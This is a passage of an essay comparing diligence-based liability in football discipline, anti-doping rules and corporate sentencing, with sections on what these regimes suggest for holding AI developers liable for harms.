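The FA has narrowed the defence over time. In 2014 it removed the defence for discriminatory behaviour (FA, *Change to FA Rule E20*). The wording that Cardiff City FC (2022) published in August adds three factors for the panel to consider: how far the club discharged its duty, how severe the incident was, and whether similar incidents had happened before and what the club did about them. The first and third concern the club's precautions. Severity is a strange addition, because serious disorder can occur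 even at a well-run club, and counting it against the club invites the hindsight that a diligence test is supposed to exclude. The same wording applied in the 2025–26 season, as Rule E21.5.

The table compares the three organisations' rules.

| Rule | Is a careful club liable? | What precautions can do |
|---|---|---|
| UEFA, organisation of the match | No, if it proves it wasn't negligent in any way | Remove liability |
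| UEFA, supporters' disorder | Yes | A quick reaction may reduce the sanction |
| UEFA, supporters' racist conduct | Yes | Effective prevention may reduce the sanction |
| FIFA, supporters' racist conduct | Yes | An approved plan may take the sanction below the minimum |
| Cardiff City FC's copy of the FA rule, ordinary misconduct | No, if it proves lack of control and all due diligence | Remove liability |
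| The same FA rule, discriminatory misconduct | Yes | Reduce the sanction |

#### Arsenal's lone pitch invader

Arsenal used the defence successfully in the FA's *The Football Association and Arsenal Football Club PLC* (2019). After Arsenal scored a penalty against Manchester United on 10 March 2019, a supporter ran onto the pitch, pushed a United player and joined the celebrations. He was on the pitch for 14 seconds before a steward reached him.

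Arsenal had a written plan for pitch invasions, which the Premier League's security consultant had reviewed the month before. Earlier on the day of the match, a spectator had run onto the pitch during Birmingham's game against Aston Villa. Arsenal's safety manager responded by showing the footage to the stewards' supervisors before kick-off and changing the plan so that all eight members of the pitch team would run on together.

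The FA's own expert called the planning thorough but found many faults in its execution. Two stewards at the bottom of the gangway had left a gap between them, and one of them seemed to be half facing the pitch. A member of the pitch team fell over an advertising board, and only four of the team's eight members ran onto the pitch.

The FA also argued that if the stewards could have stopped the man, then the club did have control over him, and the first part of the defence failed. The commission, an independent panel of three, rejected this argument. Better stewarding could prevent nearly every incident, so on the FA's reading even a very careful club would almost never have a defence, and clubs would in effect be strictly liable.

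Instead the commission followed an earlier decision about West Ham. Clubs control their players and employees but not their supporters, so the case depended on whether Arsenal had been diligent. The West Ham decision had defined diligence as taking all the reasonable steps a prudent and conscientious person would have taken with the information available at the time, without hindsight and without demanding perfection. The commission found that Arsenal had met this test and dismissed the charge. In a later case against Nottingham Forest, a commission of the FA (2023) still treated the West Ham decision as the proper approach.

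#### Crystal Palace's banner

David Phillips, the lawyer who chaired the Arsenal commission, also chaired the one that ruled against Crystal Palace in February 2026. Palace supporters had unfurled an offensive banner, 8 to 10 metres high and 12 to 15 metres wide, during a match against Nottingham Forest the previous August. Stewards arrived within about 30 seconds, and the supporters took it down after about two minutes.

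According to the FA (2026), Palace searched everyone who entered that stand because it regarded those supporters as higher risk. The FA's expert found it hard to identify any failings in the club's planning. But the club had given the supporters a storage room for their banners, and its search policy did not include the room, which the commission considered a significant oversight. The commission had also expected to see a risk assessment for that match and a record of a search of the stadium before the gates opened.

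The unsearched storage room is a good reason to reject the defence, because checking where supporters keep their banners is an easy and obvious precaution for a club that already searches every supporter. The commission's other reason, that the club had no effective policy against smuggling banners because somebody had got one in, is much worse. By that logic the defence could never succeed, since cases reach a panel only after a policy has failed. The FA had made a similar argument in the Arsenal case, that the contact with the player itself proved insufficient diligence, and had lost.

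Palace's precautions still reduced its fine. The commission described the club as responsible, found "substantial mitigation" and set the fine at £50,000, though it didn't say what the fine would otherwise have been. It also noted that Palace had denied the charge. A club that pleads due diligence and loses may therefore get less credit than if it had admitted the offence and presented the same evidence as mitigation.

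Clubs can offer evidence of diligence in mitigation even where the defence is unavailable. When the FA charged Cardiff City over homophobic chanting, the commission accepted that such evidence was relevant to the sanction. The commission took the same view in the FA's (2023) case against Carlisle United over a pitch invasion, where the club had admitted the offence and not raised the defence. English football thus combines a complete defence for clubs that meet a threshold of diligence with a discretionary reduction in sanction for those that don't, so a club that narrowly misses the threshold can still receive some credit for its efforts.

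#### Lincoln City's briefing notes

In September 2025 Lincoln City supporters sang a homophobic chant at a cup match against Chelsea. Lincoln admitted the charges and asked the commission to take its preparations into account. It had mentioned homophobic chanting in its safety briefing, on which someone had written the expected chant by hand. It had also made announcements during the match, and its chief executive had gone into the stand to speak to supporters.

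According to the FA (2026), the commission was not persuaded that Lincoln had prepared adequately. It observed that Chelsea's opponents have sung this chant for years, yet Lincoln had no clear plan for responding to it. The chief executive could not tell the commission how much of the briefing had reached the stewards in the stands. The commission also listed documents it would have expected to see but had not, including stewards' reports and a log of when complaints came in and how staff responded.

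The commission looked at the briefing document and also asked whether its contents had reached anybody who could act on them, which is a fairly sophisticated way to test for cosmetic compliance. But several of the missing items were records, so a club that reads the decision will learn to keep a log. That would be useful if the log helps staff respond faster, but less useful if they write it up afterwards for the next panel.

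#### How far fines vary

The size of fines in English football is hard to predict. The FA's *Tottenham Hotspur sanctioned for crowd misconduct* reports that a commission imposed a £150,000 fine, a warning and an action plan for discriminatory behaviour by Tottenham supporters in 2024. An appeal board then halved the fine to £75,000. Earlier, Aston Villa had been fined £200,000 for a series of pitch incursions with aggravating features, while Blackpool was fined £50,000 for one that caused a match to be abandoned. *How do we address inconsistent pitch invasion sanctions?* gives both figures and criticises commissions for also differing over what due diligence means. A club that knows neither the likely fine nor the standard it must meet can't work out how much it would save by hiring more stewards.

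### Whether the sanctions reduce disorder

UEFA clearly thinks its sanctions affect clubs' behaviour. In June 2026 it tripled the standard fine for a pitch invasion, from €5,000 to €15,000 for a first offence and from €8,000 to €24,000 for a second. The letter RFEF circulated gives deterrence as the reason but includes no figures on how clubs responded to the old fines. Even the new fines are small compared with what a Champions League club earns.

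The increase will be difficult to evaluate because UEFA simultaneously shortened the period in which a second invasion counts as a repeat offence, from two years to one. The number of recorded repeat offences will therefore fall even if crowds and stewards behave as before. A fair comparison would have to count second invasions over the same length of time before and after the change.

Lincoln's supporters offended again before the club had been sanctioned for an earlier offence, so the case doesn't show that sanctions fail to deter. They sang a sectarian chant at a match against Wrexham in May 2025, but the commission in that case met on 7 October, two weeks after the Chelsea match. It fined Lincoln £8,500 and gave it a 13-point action plan. At most, the case shows that a pending investigation was not enough to prevent another offence.

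### From football clubs to AI developers

Clubs and frontier developers both face liability for people they don't employ. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, much as a club can search supporters and post stewards, but a determined person will sometimes get past either. The West Ham decision distinguished employees from supporters. A malicious user resembles a supporter, and a developer could reasonably say that it had no control over him. An AI model that does damage without a user's direction is closer to an employee such as a player. The developer trained the model and chose to deploy it, so a lack of control should be much harder to show.

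An AI statute could also combine the rules as UEFA does. The club is strictly liable, the panel considers its diligence when setting the fine, and diligence doesn't reduce compensation. Under such a statute, a regulator could reduce its fine for a well-prepared developer while the injured hospital recovers its full loss. UEFA's reason for strict liability, that it can't punish spectators, applies less well to AI because governments can prosecute people who misuse AI, at least when they can find them.

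A discount for reacting quickly would favour AI developers that restrict access to their models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a suspicious user within minutes, much as a club can send stewards onto the pitch. Once it has published the model's weights, it cannot do this to people running their own copies. Favouring restricted access may be desirable where the model is dangerous, although publication has benefits too.

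Football panels have much better evidence than a court would have about an AI developer. Cameras film the incident, UEFA's officials write reports on it, and the experts know what other clubs do. In the Arsenal case, the FA's expert could compare the number of stewards with the numbers at similar clubs. Outsiders see little of the safety testing at AI companies, and the companies are still working out which tests are worth doing.

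Incidents in football are also frequent. UEFA's disciplinary page lists decisions affecting the attendance of four clubs' supporters on a single day, 19 February 2026. A club that stewards a match badly soon receives a modest fine and can do better at the next one. Most of these fines punish conduct that injured nobody but could have, so the system somewhat resembles Weil's proposal to penalise AI near misses before a catastrophe. It works because flares and pitch invaders are common and easy to count. If AI catastrophes come without a run of smaller incidents, developers will have no such chance to learn, and raising the penalty for repeat offences will be pointless.

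The sums in football are also much smaller. UEFA's fines can't exceed €10 million, and the standard ones are a tiny fraction of that. Major clubs can pay them, so the judgment-proof problem hardly arises, though it would be the main difficulty in a $200 billion AI accident. UEFA's panels can also close a stadium, deduct points or exclude a club from competitions, as happened to Feyenoord. These sanctions take away future income and prestige, so they can hurt even a club with little cash. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be an order to withdraw a model or a ban on releasing the next one.

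Clubs also do not choose their level of activity in the way that developers do, because UEFA decides how many European matches there are. UEFA shortened the repeat-offence period to reduce the effect on clubs, giving the growing number of matches as its reason. Softening a penalty because activity has increased is reasonable when the governing body sets the calendar. Doing the same for a developer that decides how many models to release would remove one of the main advantages of strict liability.

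Finally, football's governing bodies have powers over clubs that no single institution has over AI developers. UEFA's executive committee approves the rules and appoints both the inspectors who bring cases and the panel members who decide them. As checks on this power, the 2024 edition of the rules bars panel members from belonging to UEFA's other organs, and clubs can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. An English commission has also been willing to rule against the FA, as in the Arsenal case. Still, the arrangement depends on clubs agreeing to the rules in order to compete.

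Football's disciplinary system also decides cases quickly. UEFA's *Decisions 16, 20 and 24 March 2026* (2026) includes sanctions for matches played in February, and the FA's commission decided the Arsenal case within three months of the match. A legislature that wanted similar speed for AI would have to create a body that developers cannot refuse to join, give it access to their systems, and decide who appoints its judges.

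## Anti-doping: sanctions graded by fault

Under anti-doping rules, an athlete has committed a violation if a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in their sample, regardless of fault. How careful the athlete was then affects the length of the ban. English football's due diligence defence combines these questions of violation and punishment.

The rules come from the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports organisations first adopted in 2004. According to Sport Integrity Australia, a revised edition appears about every six years. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps this two-step structure.

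### From a positive test to a ban

First, the anti-doping organisation has to satisfy a panel that the substance was in the sample. The standard of proof lies between the usual civil and criminal standards, but a laboratory result normally meets it because panels presume that accredited laboratories followed the correct procedures. In an individual sport, an athlete who fails a test at a competition automatically loses their result from that competition, along with any medal, ranking points and prize money.

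In the second step, most of the burden of proof moves to the athlete. For example, the ban for a first offence involving an anabolic steroid starts at four years, but the athlete can shorten it by proving certain facts, usually on the balance of probabilities.

| What the athlete can prove | Ban under the 2027 Code |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years |
| How the substance got in, and that taking it had nothing to do with sport | 3 years |
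| By reliable scientific evidence, that the result is incompatible with deliberate use, but not how the substance got in | 2 years, with no further reduction for lack of fault |
| How the substance got in, and that the violation was not intentional | 2 years |
| The same, and no significant fault | 1 to 2 years, or a reprimand to 2 years if the source was contaminated |
| The same, and no fault at all | None |

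The Code sets lighter sanctions for "specified" substances, which athletes are more likely to take for reasons unrelated to performance, such as the stimulants in some cold medicines. The default ban is two years, and the anti-doping organisation has to prove intent to raise it to four. An athlete without significant fault may get only a reprimand.

"No fault or negligence" requires that the athlete could not have known or suspected the violation "even with the exercise of utmost caution". WADA gives the example of sabotage by a competitor. Contaminated vitamins generally don't qualify, and neither do drugs given by the athlete's own doctor or slipped into the athlete's food by a spouse. "No significant fault or negligence" means that the athlete was at fault, but not seriously, given the circumstances. Panels may consider the athlete's experience and how much risk he should have perceived,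 but they may not shorten a ban because it would cost him a lot of money or end his career.

In terms of the economic model, the full exemption works like negligence with a reversed burden of proof and a standard well above the efficient level of care, so an athlete who takes every precaution worth its cost can still receive a ban.

Athletes usually also have to show how the substance entered their body. They must prove that the source they name was probably the real one, not just a possible one, including when and how the exposure happened. The rule prevents a cheat from blaming an invented source, such as contaminated meat, but an innocent athlete may not discover the real source until weeks later, when the evidence has gone.

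### What changes in 2027

The most important change for careful athletes is a broader rule on contamination. The current edition allows the widest range of reductions for contaminated products, such as a supplement with an undeclared ingredient. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* explains that athletes who absorb a substance from food or physical contact must prove that they bore no fault at all. If they narrowly fail, they face a ban of at least 12 months. The 2027 Code's new term "contaminated source" covers food, drink and contact, so a panel can choose any sanction from a reprimand to a two-year ban.

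The new rule replaces a threshold with a gradual reduction in the ban. Under the old rule, a panel that found even a small mistake had to add at least a year to the ban, which gave it a reason to overlook the mistake. Now it can acknowledge the mistake and impose a month or two.

The 2027 Code also adds the three-year ban and writes the scientific route to a two-year ban into the rules. A comment calls that route the "narrowest of corridors". Past negative tests, testimony from supporters and a lack of motive aren't enough, and hair tests are unlikely to help.

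A medicine or supplement counts as a contaminated source only if neither the label nor "a reasonable artificial intelligence or comparable search" would have revealed the substance. The older definition referred to an internet search. As search tools improve, athletes will have to identify more substances, even if the Code is not amended. This is one way to keep a diligence standard up to date, though an athlete may struggle to prove later what an AI system would have answered on a particular day.

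### Grading fault in months

The Code gives panels no method for converting a degree of fault into a number of months. In *Robert Kendrick v. ITF* (2011), the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) chose from a range of zero to 24 months, according to how far the player had departed from the expected standard of behaviour. In 2013, it offered a more systematic method in *Cilic v ITF* (2013/A/3327).

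The Croatian tennis player Marin Čilić tested positive for the stimulant nikethamide at a tournament in Munich, according to New York Tennis Magazine's *Cilic Suspended Nine Months for Violating ITF Anti-Doping Policy* (2013). The drug was in glucose tablets from a pharmacy. Čilić had looked at the label but confused nikethamide with nicotinamide, a harmless vitamin. The International Tennis Federation's tribunal banned him for nine months, though Sports Illustrated's *Five things to know about ITF's decision to ban Marin Cilic* (2013) describes the tribunal as sympathetic to his mistake.

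CAS divided the 24-month range into three bands.

| Degree of fault | Range | Typical ban |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 8 months | 4 months |
| Normal | 8 to 16 months | 12 months |
| Considerable | 16 to 24 months | 20 months |

The panel first picks a band by comparing the athlete's precautions with those of a reasonable person in the same situation. Athletes can read the label, check each ingredient against the list of prohibited substances, search for the product online, buy it from a reliable supplier and consult an expert. CAS expects less of them when a substance is prohibited only during competitions and they take it at another time.

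The panel can then shorten the ban, usually within the same band, if the athlete was young, poorly educated about anti-doping, dealing with an unfamiliar language or under severe stress. For example, a 19-year-old who swallowed a medicine without checking it might start at 20 months and get 17. CAS found Čilić's fault light and gave him four months. According to an agency report reproduced in *Another Case of Punishment Too Strong for the Crime* (2013), CAS called the original nine months "too severe", and the federation had asked for up to two years.

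The top band fits poorly with today's rules, because athletes with significant fault no longer qualify for a reduction. Some later panels have therefore used two bands of 12 months each, for light and normal fault. A typical case of light fault then leads to a ban of six months instead of four for the same conduct.

Compared with a fixed ban, the scale can strengthen an athlete's incentive to make basic checks but weaken the incentive to take further precautions. Suppose reading labels and searching online would halve the risk of an accidental positive test from 2 to 1 per cent and move the athlete from considerable to light fault. These checks would reduce the expected ban by 0.24 months under a fixed 24-month ban, and by 0.36 months under the scale, with typical bans of 20 months for considerable fault and 4 months for light fault. If further precautions halved the risk again and removed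 all fault, they would reduce the expected ban by 0.12 months under the fixed ban but only 0.04 months under the scale. These figures exclude the competition results the athlete would lose in either case.

### Jannik Sinner's physiotherapist

The Independent Tribunal (2024) had to decide in Jannik Sinner's case how far an athlete must anticipate other people's mistakes. Sinner, the world's top-ranked male tennis player by the time of the decision, had tested positive twice in March 2024 for traces of clostebol, an anabolic steroid. His fitness coach, Umberto Ferrara, had bought a healing spray containing clostebol in Italy and recommended it to the physiotherapist, Giacomo Naldi, who had cut his finger. Naldi used the spray for nine days while giving daily bare-handed massages to Sinner, who had small cuts and sores from a skin condition.

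Sinner admitted both violations, and the International Tennis Integrity Agency accepted his account of the source. The dispute was entirely about fault.

| Person | Precautions | Lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Sinner | Hired experienced staff, including a coach with pharmaceutical training; asked about new medicines; asked Naldi whether he was treating the cut | Didn't ask again after the first answer, which was "no" and was true at the time |
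| Ferrara | Warned Naldi about the spray, according to the tribunal; kept it in his own bathroom | Gave a prohibited substance to a man who would be massaging the player |
| Naldi | Used the spray only in Ferrara's bathroom | Didn't read the label or wear gloves; couldn't remember washing his hands before one treatment |

The tribunal had to decide whether Ferrara's and Naldi's lapses counted against Sinner. His lawyers argued that they didn't, citing CAS's *Maria Sharapova v. ITF* (2016). Under that decision, an athlete who delegates anti-doping work is responsible for choosing, instructing and supervising the delegate properly, but the delegate's mistake is not automatically the athlete's fault. The Code's comment about an athlete's own doctor supported the opposite conclusion. The tribunal thought the comment could cover physiotherapists, but not contamination that neither man intended.

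It concluded that Sinner had exercised utmost caution, and it imposed no ban. He still lost his results, points and prize money from the Indian Wells tournament, where he gave the first positive sample.

The finding that Sinner had done "all that is possible" is generous. A second question about the cut, or a rule that staff wear gloves, would probably have prevented the violation. The tribunal's better argument was that he had no reason to suspect a risk. It compared him to Richard Gasquet, a tennis player whom CAS cleared after he absorbed cocaine by kissing a woman he had just met. But Sinner employed the people who contaminated him, whereas Gasquet had no control over what a stranger took. The reasoning also gives players an incentive not to ask questions, because a player who learned about the spray and failed to act would be in a much worse position than one who never asked.

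WADA appealed, arguing that athletes are responsible for their staff's negligence, and Sinner accepted a three-month ban in a settlement in February 2025. According to Bird & Bird, a panel that found him slightly at fault under the old rules would have had to ban him for 12 to 24 months. The settlement therefore gave him a shorter ban than the ordinary fault provisions allowed. Under the 2027 Code, which expressly covers contact with another person, a panel could impose a three-month ban itself.

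### How consistent are the panels?

On appeal, CAS shortened the bans of the four tennis players below by between a third and just over half, which gives some idea of how much panels disagree.

| Player | First ban | Ban after appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitar Kutrovsky | 24 months | 15 months |
| Marin Čilić | 9 months | 4 months |
| Viktor Troicki | 18 months | 12 months |
| Maria Sharapova | 24 months | 15 months |

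Kutrovsky had taken a supplement containing a stimulant. Doping.nl's *CAS 2012/A/2804 Dimitar Kutrovsky v. International Tennis Federation (ITF)* shows that the panel started at 12 months, the minimum under the provision it applied, and added time for fault. Troicki's case, described in CAS's *Viktor Troicki's Suspension Reduced to One Year* (2013), was about a blood sample he didn't provide. Sharapova had failed to notice that her medicine had been prohibited. In *A review of the CAS panel's decision to reduce Sharapova's doping ban*, Rudkin (2016) recalls predicting that she would probably get no reduction unless CAS saw the facts very differently.

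All four players won at least part of their appeal, so their cases can't show how often panels reduce bans or how often CAS agrees with the first tribunal. The cases do show that two panels can judge the same conduct very differently. As with other uncertain standards, athletes may respond to this uncertainty by taking too much care or too little.

One proposal for 2027, according to AIPS Asia, would require the athlete's consent before a no-fault case is published. This would protect innocent athletes' reputations, but it could hide the decisions that best show which precautions panels consider enough.

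### Athletes who can't prove where it came from

Critics say reductions favour athletes who can afford lawyers and scientists. Sinner had a barrister, two solicitors and his own expert. His lawyers applied to lift each provisional suspension on the day it began, and he spent only a few days suspended. An athlete with a part-time job and no lawyer might need weeks to find out what to argue.

An agency that tests an athlete's explanation at its own expense narrows the gap between rich and poor athletes. The agency did this in Sinner's case, holding ten interviews with him and his team and instructing two of the three experts, who found his explanation plausible. But someone has to come up with the explanation first, and Sinner's depended on staff who remembered the spray and on a bank record of its purchase.

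The discount for early admission may widen the gap between athletes who can pay for a good defence and those who can't. An athlete who accepts the charge and the proposed ban within 20 days gets a 25 per cent reduction, from four years to three, but gives up any reduction for lack of fault. Suppose an innocent athlete has a 40 per cent chance of proving the source and reducing the ban to two years. The expected ban after a hearing is 3.2 years, so admitting the violation is better even before legal costs. If good experts raised that chance to 80 per cent, the expected ban would fall to 2.4 years, and a hearing would be worthwhile for anyone who could pay for it.

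A related criticism is that some innocent athletes can never prove the source of the banned substance. Under the 2027 Code, even an athlete who shows scientifically that they didn't take it deliberately gets two years, the same as one who carelessly took a steroid and can prove where it came from. WADA's strict limits on this route have a purpose, because cheats can also offer a clean record and character witnesses. WADA has also reduced the problem. Laboratories don't report some substances below a set concentration, so an athlete with a tiny trace may never face a charge. Recreational athletes and most minors don't have to prove the source to benefit from a lack of fault.

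CAS has occasionally been flexible about the requirement to prove the source of a prohibited substance. The Independent Tribunal describes the case of the swimmer Gabriel Santos, in which the panel could not establish how clostebol had reached him, beyond the possibility of shared household items. CAS still accepted that he could not have known about the risk. This was fair to Santos, but it makes the requirement less predictable.

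### What the two steps achieve

Separating the violation from the sanction only postpones the dispute about fault until the sanction is decided. Sinner and Čilić both admitted their violations immediately, but the lawyers then argued about precautions much as they would have in a negligence case, including the questions that are expensive to litigate, such as who knew what and what a careful person would have done.

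The separation is still useful because it allows some consequences to follow without a finding of fault. Disqualification resembles compensation, since it removes an advantage the athlete may have had over rivals, and it generally stands however short the ban. There are limited exceptions for other results. For instance, an athlete without fault can usually keep results from other competitions at the same event unless the violation probably affected them. The ban resembles a penalty, and shortening it for a careful athlete doesn't restore the disqualified result at a rival's expense. UEFA likewise allows clubs' precautions to reduce disciplinary measures but not compensation.

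An AI statute that separated compensation from fines in this way could also require developers to prove what precautions they took, as athletes must. The case for this requirement is at least as strong as in anti-doping, because developers hold most of the evidence.

The first step would be harder for AI. A urine sample usually shows whether an athlete had a prohibited substance in his body, but no comparable test can show that a particular model caused a cyberattack. Requiring developers to explain how the failure happened, as athletes must explain a positive test, would encourage them to keep good logs. But it would also penalise a careful developer whose logs are complete but whose engineers still can't work out why the model behaved as it did.

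## Corporate penalties that depend on compliance programmes

Unlike anti-doping panels, American federal courts have had a formula for turning a company's fault into a fine since November 1991. A court gives a convicted company points for culpability, and the points determine what multiple of a base fine it should pay. The court subtracts three points if the company had an effective compliance programme, meaning rules, training and checks meant to prevent and detect crimes by its own people. In the first thirty years, only 11 organisations received that deduction.

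### Working out a fine

When a court convicts a company of a fraud committed by an employee, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) usually sets the base fine at the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table of offence levels. Every company starts with 5 points, which correspond to a multiplier between 1 and 2, so a base fine of $10 million gives a range of $10 million to $20 million. The judge normally picks a fine within the range, although the guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005.

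The table shows how the company's conduct changes the range.

| What the company did | Points | Multiplier | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns a deduction | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility once caught | 3 | 0.60 to 1.20 | $6 million to $12 million |
| Had an effective programme | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4 million to $8 million |
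| Had a programme and cooperated once caught | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |
| Reported the crime itself, without a programme | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |
| Had a programme and reported the crime itself | −3 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |

A compliance programme alone reduces the fine by 60 per cent. Self-reporting is worth five points if the company reports promptly, before an investigation or disclosure is imminent, and then cooperates fully and accepts responsibility.

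The last two rows have the same range because the multiplier stops falling at zero points. A judge may consider a negative score when choosing a fine within the range, but here that can lower the fine by at most $1.5 million. So the programme deduction adds little for a company that would report its crimes anyway, although the company may discover those crimes through the programme.

The guidelines also connect the two deductions by denying credit for a compliance programme to a company that learns of a crime and unreasonably delays reporting it. If the authorities then catch the company and it cooperates, its fine range is $6 million to $12 million instead of $500,000 to $2 million. This partly addresses the worry that monitoring only produces evidence against the company, at least where the fine matters more than the lawsuits that follow publicity.

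If senior managers took part in the crime or were wilfully ignorant of it, a company with at least 5,000 employees receives five more points, which doubles the range to between $20 million and $40 million. It also normally loses the programme deduction. It can keep the deduction only if its compliance staff report directly to the board, the programme detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody running the programme was involved. A company that meets these conditions and also earns the self-reporting deduction has 2 points and a range of $4 million to $8 million. With the self-reporting deduction alone, it would have 5 points and a range of $10 million to $20 million.

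These deductions reduce only the fine, not the restitution owed to victims. Under the guidelines, courts should generally order full restitution to identifiable victims, and money the company pays goes to restitution first. Courts must also add to the fine any profit from the crime that the company won't otherwise give up.

The fine may still be too low to deter fraud. If the fraud cost victims $10 million, a company that had a programme and cooperated once caught would pay at most $12 million in restitution and fines. Payments of that size would cover the total harm from such frauds only if the authorities caught at least five in six. Under Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime, such a company would pay more.

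The base fines will soon rise with inflation. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026), the table's figure for offence level 28 rises from $10 million to $15 million for crimes committed from 1 November 2026.

### What makes a programme effective

The company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and promote a culture of obeying the law. Under the guidelines, the board has to oversee the programme, a senior manager has to take responsibility for it, and whoever runs it day to day needs adequate resources and access to the board. The company also has to train its staff, audit its own conduct, let employees report suspicions without fear of retaliation, discipline offenders and reassess its risks periodically. A small firm can do much of this informally. For example, its managers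 might train people at ordinary staff meetings and monitor them by walking around.

Under the guidelines, failing to prevent the crime in question doesn't necessarily make a programme ineffective. This avoids the mistake that the football commission made about Crystal Palace's banner. But a repeat of similar misconduct does count against a programme, as does ignoring standard industry practice.

A company receives either the full three-point deduction or none of it, but when judges choose a fine within the range, they should consider whether the company partly met the conditions for a deduction. They should also consider whether it lacked an effective programme, so lacking one can both deny a company the lower range and push its fine towards the top of the higher one.

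### Eleven organisations in thirty years

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reports that courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and that eleven received the deduction for an effective compliance programme. Only the 2,421 organisations to which courts applied the fine formula could have earned the deduction, and about 0.5 per cent of them did.

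The deduction for compliance programmes remains rare. The fiscal 2024 chart in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations* shows no organisation receiving it. In fiscal 2025, according to the Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*, one of 36 organisations received it and none received the deduction for self-reporting.

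The simplest explanation is that most convicted organisations have no programme to reward. Grilli and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent had none, and they suggest that lacking an effective programme may contribute to prosecution. But 70.4 per cent of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and many law-abiding businesses of that size probably have no compliance programme. Without a comparison group, the 89.6 per cent figure is weak evidence about whether programmes prevent crime.

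This explanation also fits recent years less well. In fiscal 2021, 58 per cent of sentenced organisations reported having some kind of programme. If lacking one were the main obstacle, courts should have been granting many more deductions by then.

Prosecutors may be filtering out companies with good programmes before their cases reach a judge. Since 1999 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to weigh a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) covers the programme's adequacy both when the crime happened and when prosecutors make that decision. A company with a good programme might avoid charges entirely, or it might sign a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors eventually drop the charges if the company meets certain conditions. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced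 Organizations* makes clear that the Commission collects no data on such agreements. If prosecutors do filter cases this way, the low count could mean that companies with good programmes are rewarded earlier, and by more than the deduction.

The deduction may also be too hard to get. Of the organisations sentenced under the formula, 58.3 per cent received extra points because people in authority took part in the crime or tolerated it. In a small firm the offender is often the owner, and a programme is unlikely to be effective when the person in charge of it is committing the crime. The Commission loosened the rules in 2004, when it replaced an automatic bar for small organisations with a presumption that they could rebut, and again in 2010, when it added the exception for programmes that catch senior managers. Neither change noticeably increased how often organisations received the deduction.

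For many companies, the deduction for having a compliance programme isn't worth arguing for. The median fine was $100,000, so a company might spend more on lawyers and experts than it could save. Nearly 93 per cent of organisations pleaded guilty, and about a third could not pay their whole fine. The formula for fines also excludes environmental crimes and most food and drug crimes, where a safety programme might matter most.

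These explanations are compatible, but filtering by prosecutors probably matters a lot for large companies, and the involvement of owners and managers for small ones. Grilli and colleagues' findings about the 11 organisations fit this. Six had fewer than 50 employees, and none had reported its own crime. The guidelines were designed to reward companies whose programmes find crimes that the companies then report, but such companies may well have avoided conviction.

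The sentencing record can't show whether the deduction for compliance programmes works, because the crimes a programme prevents never reach court. Studies of companies that police themselves are a better test. Grilli and colleagues regard the widespread acceptance of the sentencing guidelines' criteria as the guidelines' most significant achievement, and agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission have based their own policies on them. That is good evidence that companies and regulators adopted the criteria, but not that companies commit fewer crimes. An AI law with a similar discount would have the same problem unless it required regulators to publish the cases they decided not to pursue.

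### Complete defences in British law

British law goes further than the American guidelines and acquits a company whose procedures were good enough. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win it business, even if its managers didn't know. The company has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery. In tort terms, this is negligence with the burden of proof reversed, except that a company found liable is convicted and faces an unlimited fine.

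The Ministry of Justice's guidance sets out six principles. Procedures should be proportionate to the risk, senior managers should be committed to them, and the company should assess its risks, check the people it deals with, communicate its policies and monitor how well they work. A court can still find that a company which followed the guidance did too little.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. It covers frauds meant to benefit the company or its clients. To avoid liability, the company must prove that it had procedures that were "reasonable in all the circumstances", or that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office's guidance uses nearly the same six principles, and advises companies to record any decision not to act on a risk and who authorised it. It also warns that a company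 will rarely be able to justify not even having assessed its risks, so wilful ignorance is seldom a defence.

"Adequate" sounds stricter than "reasonable", because a critic can call any procedures that failed to stop a bribe inadequate. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 rejected this reading and wanted the guidance to make clear that "adequate" means no more than reasonable in the circumstances.

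The Bribery Act applies to businesses of any size, but the fraud offence applies only to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Most of the organisations in the American sentencing record would be too small for the fraud offence to apply.

Juries have rarely had to consider the bribery defence. The best-known case involved Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees. Two payments totalling £10,000 had helped it win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the bribes, stopped a third payment and told the police. The company argued that its general policies on honesty, contract clauses and payment controls were adequate for such a small business. In 2018 a jury disagreed and convicted it. By then Skansen was dormant and had no assets, so the judge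 imposed no punishment.

The case is discouraging for companies thinking of coming forward. Skansen reported its own crime, cooperated and was still prosecuted, although it had no money to pay a fine. A small company's conviction is also weak evidence of what a multinational would need to prove.

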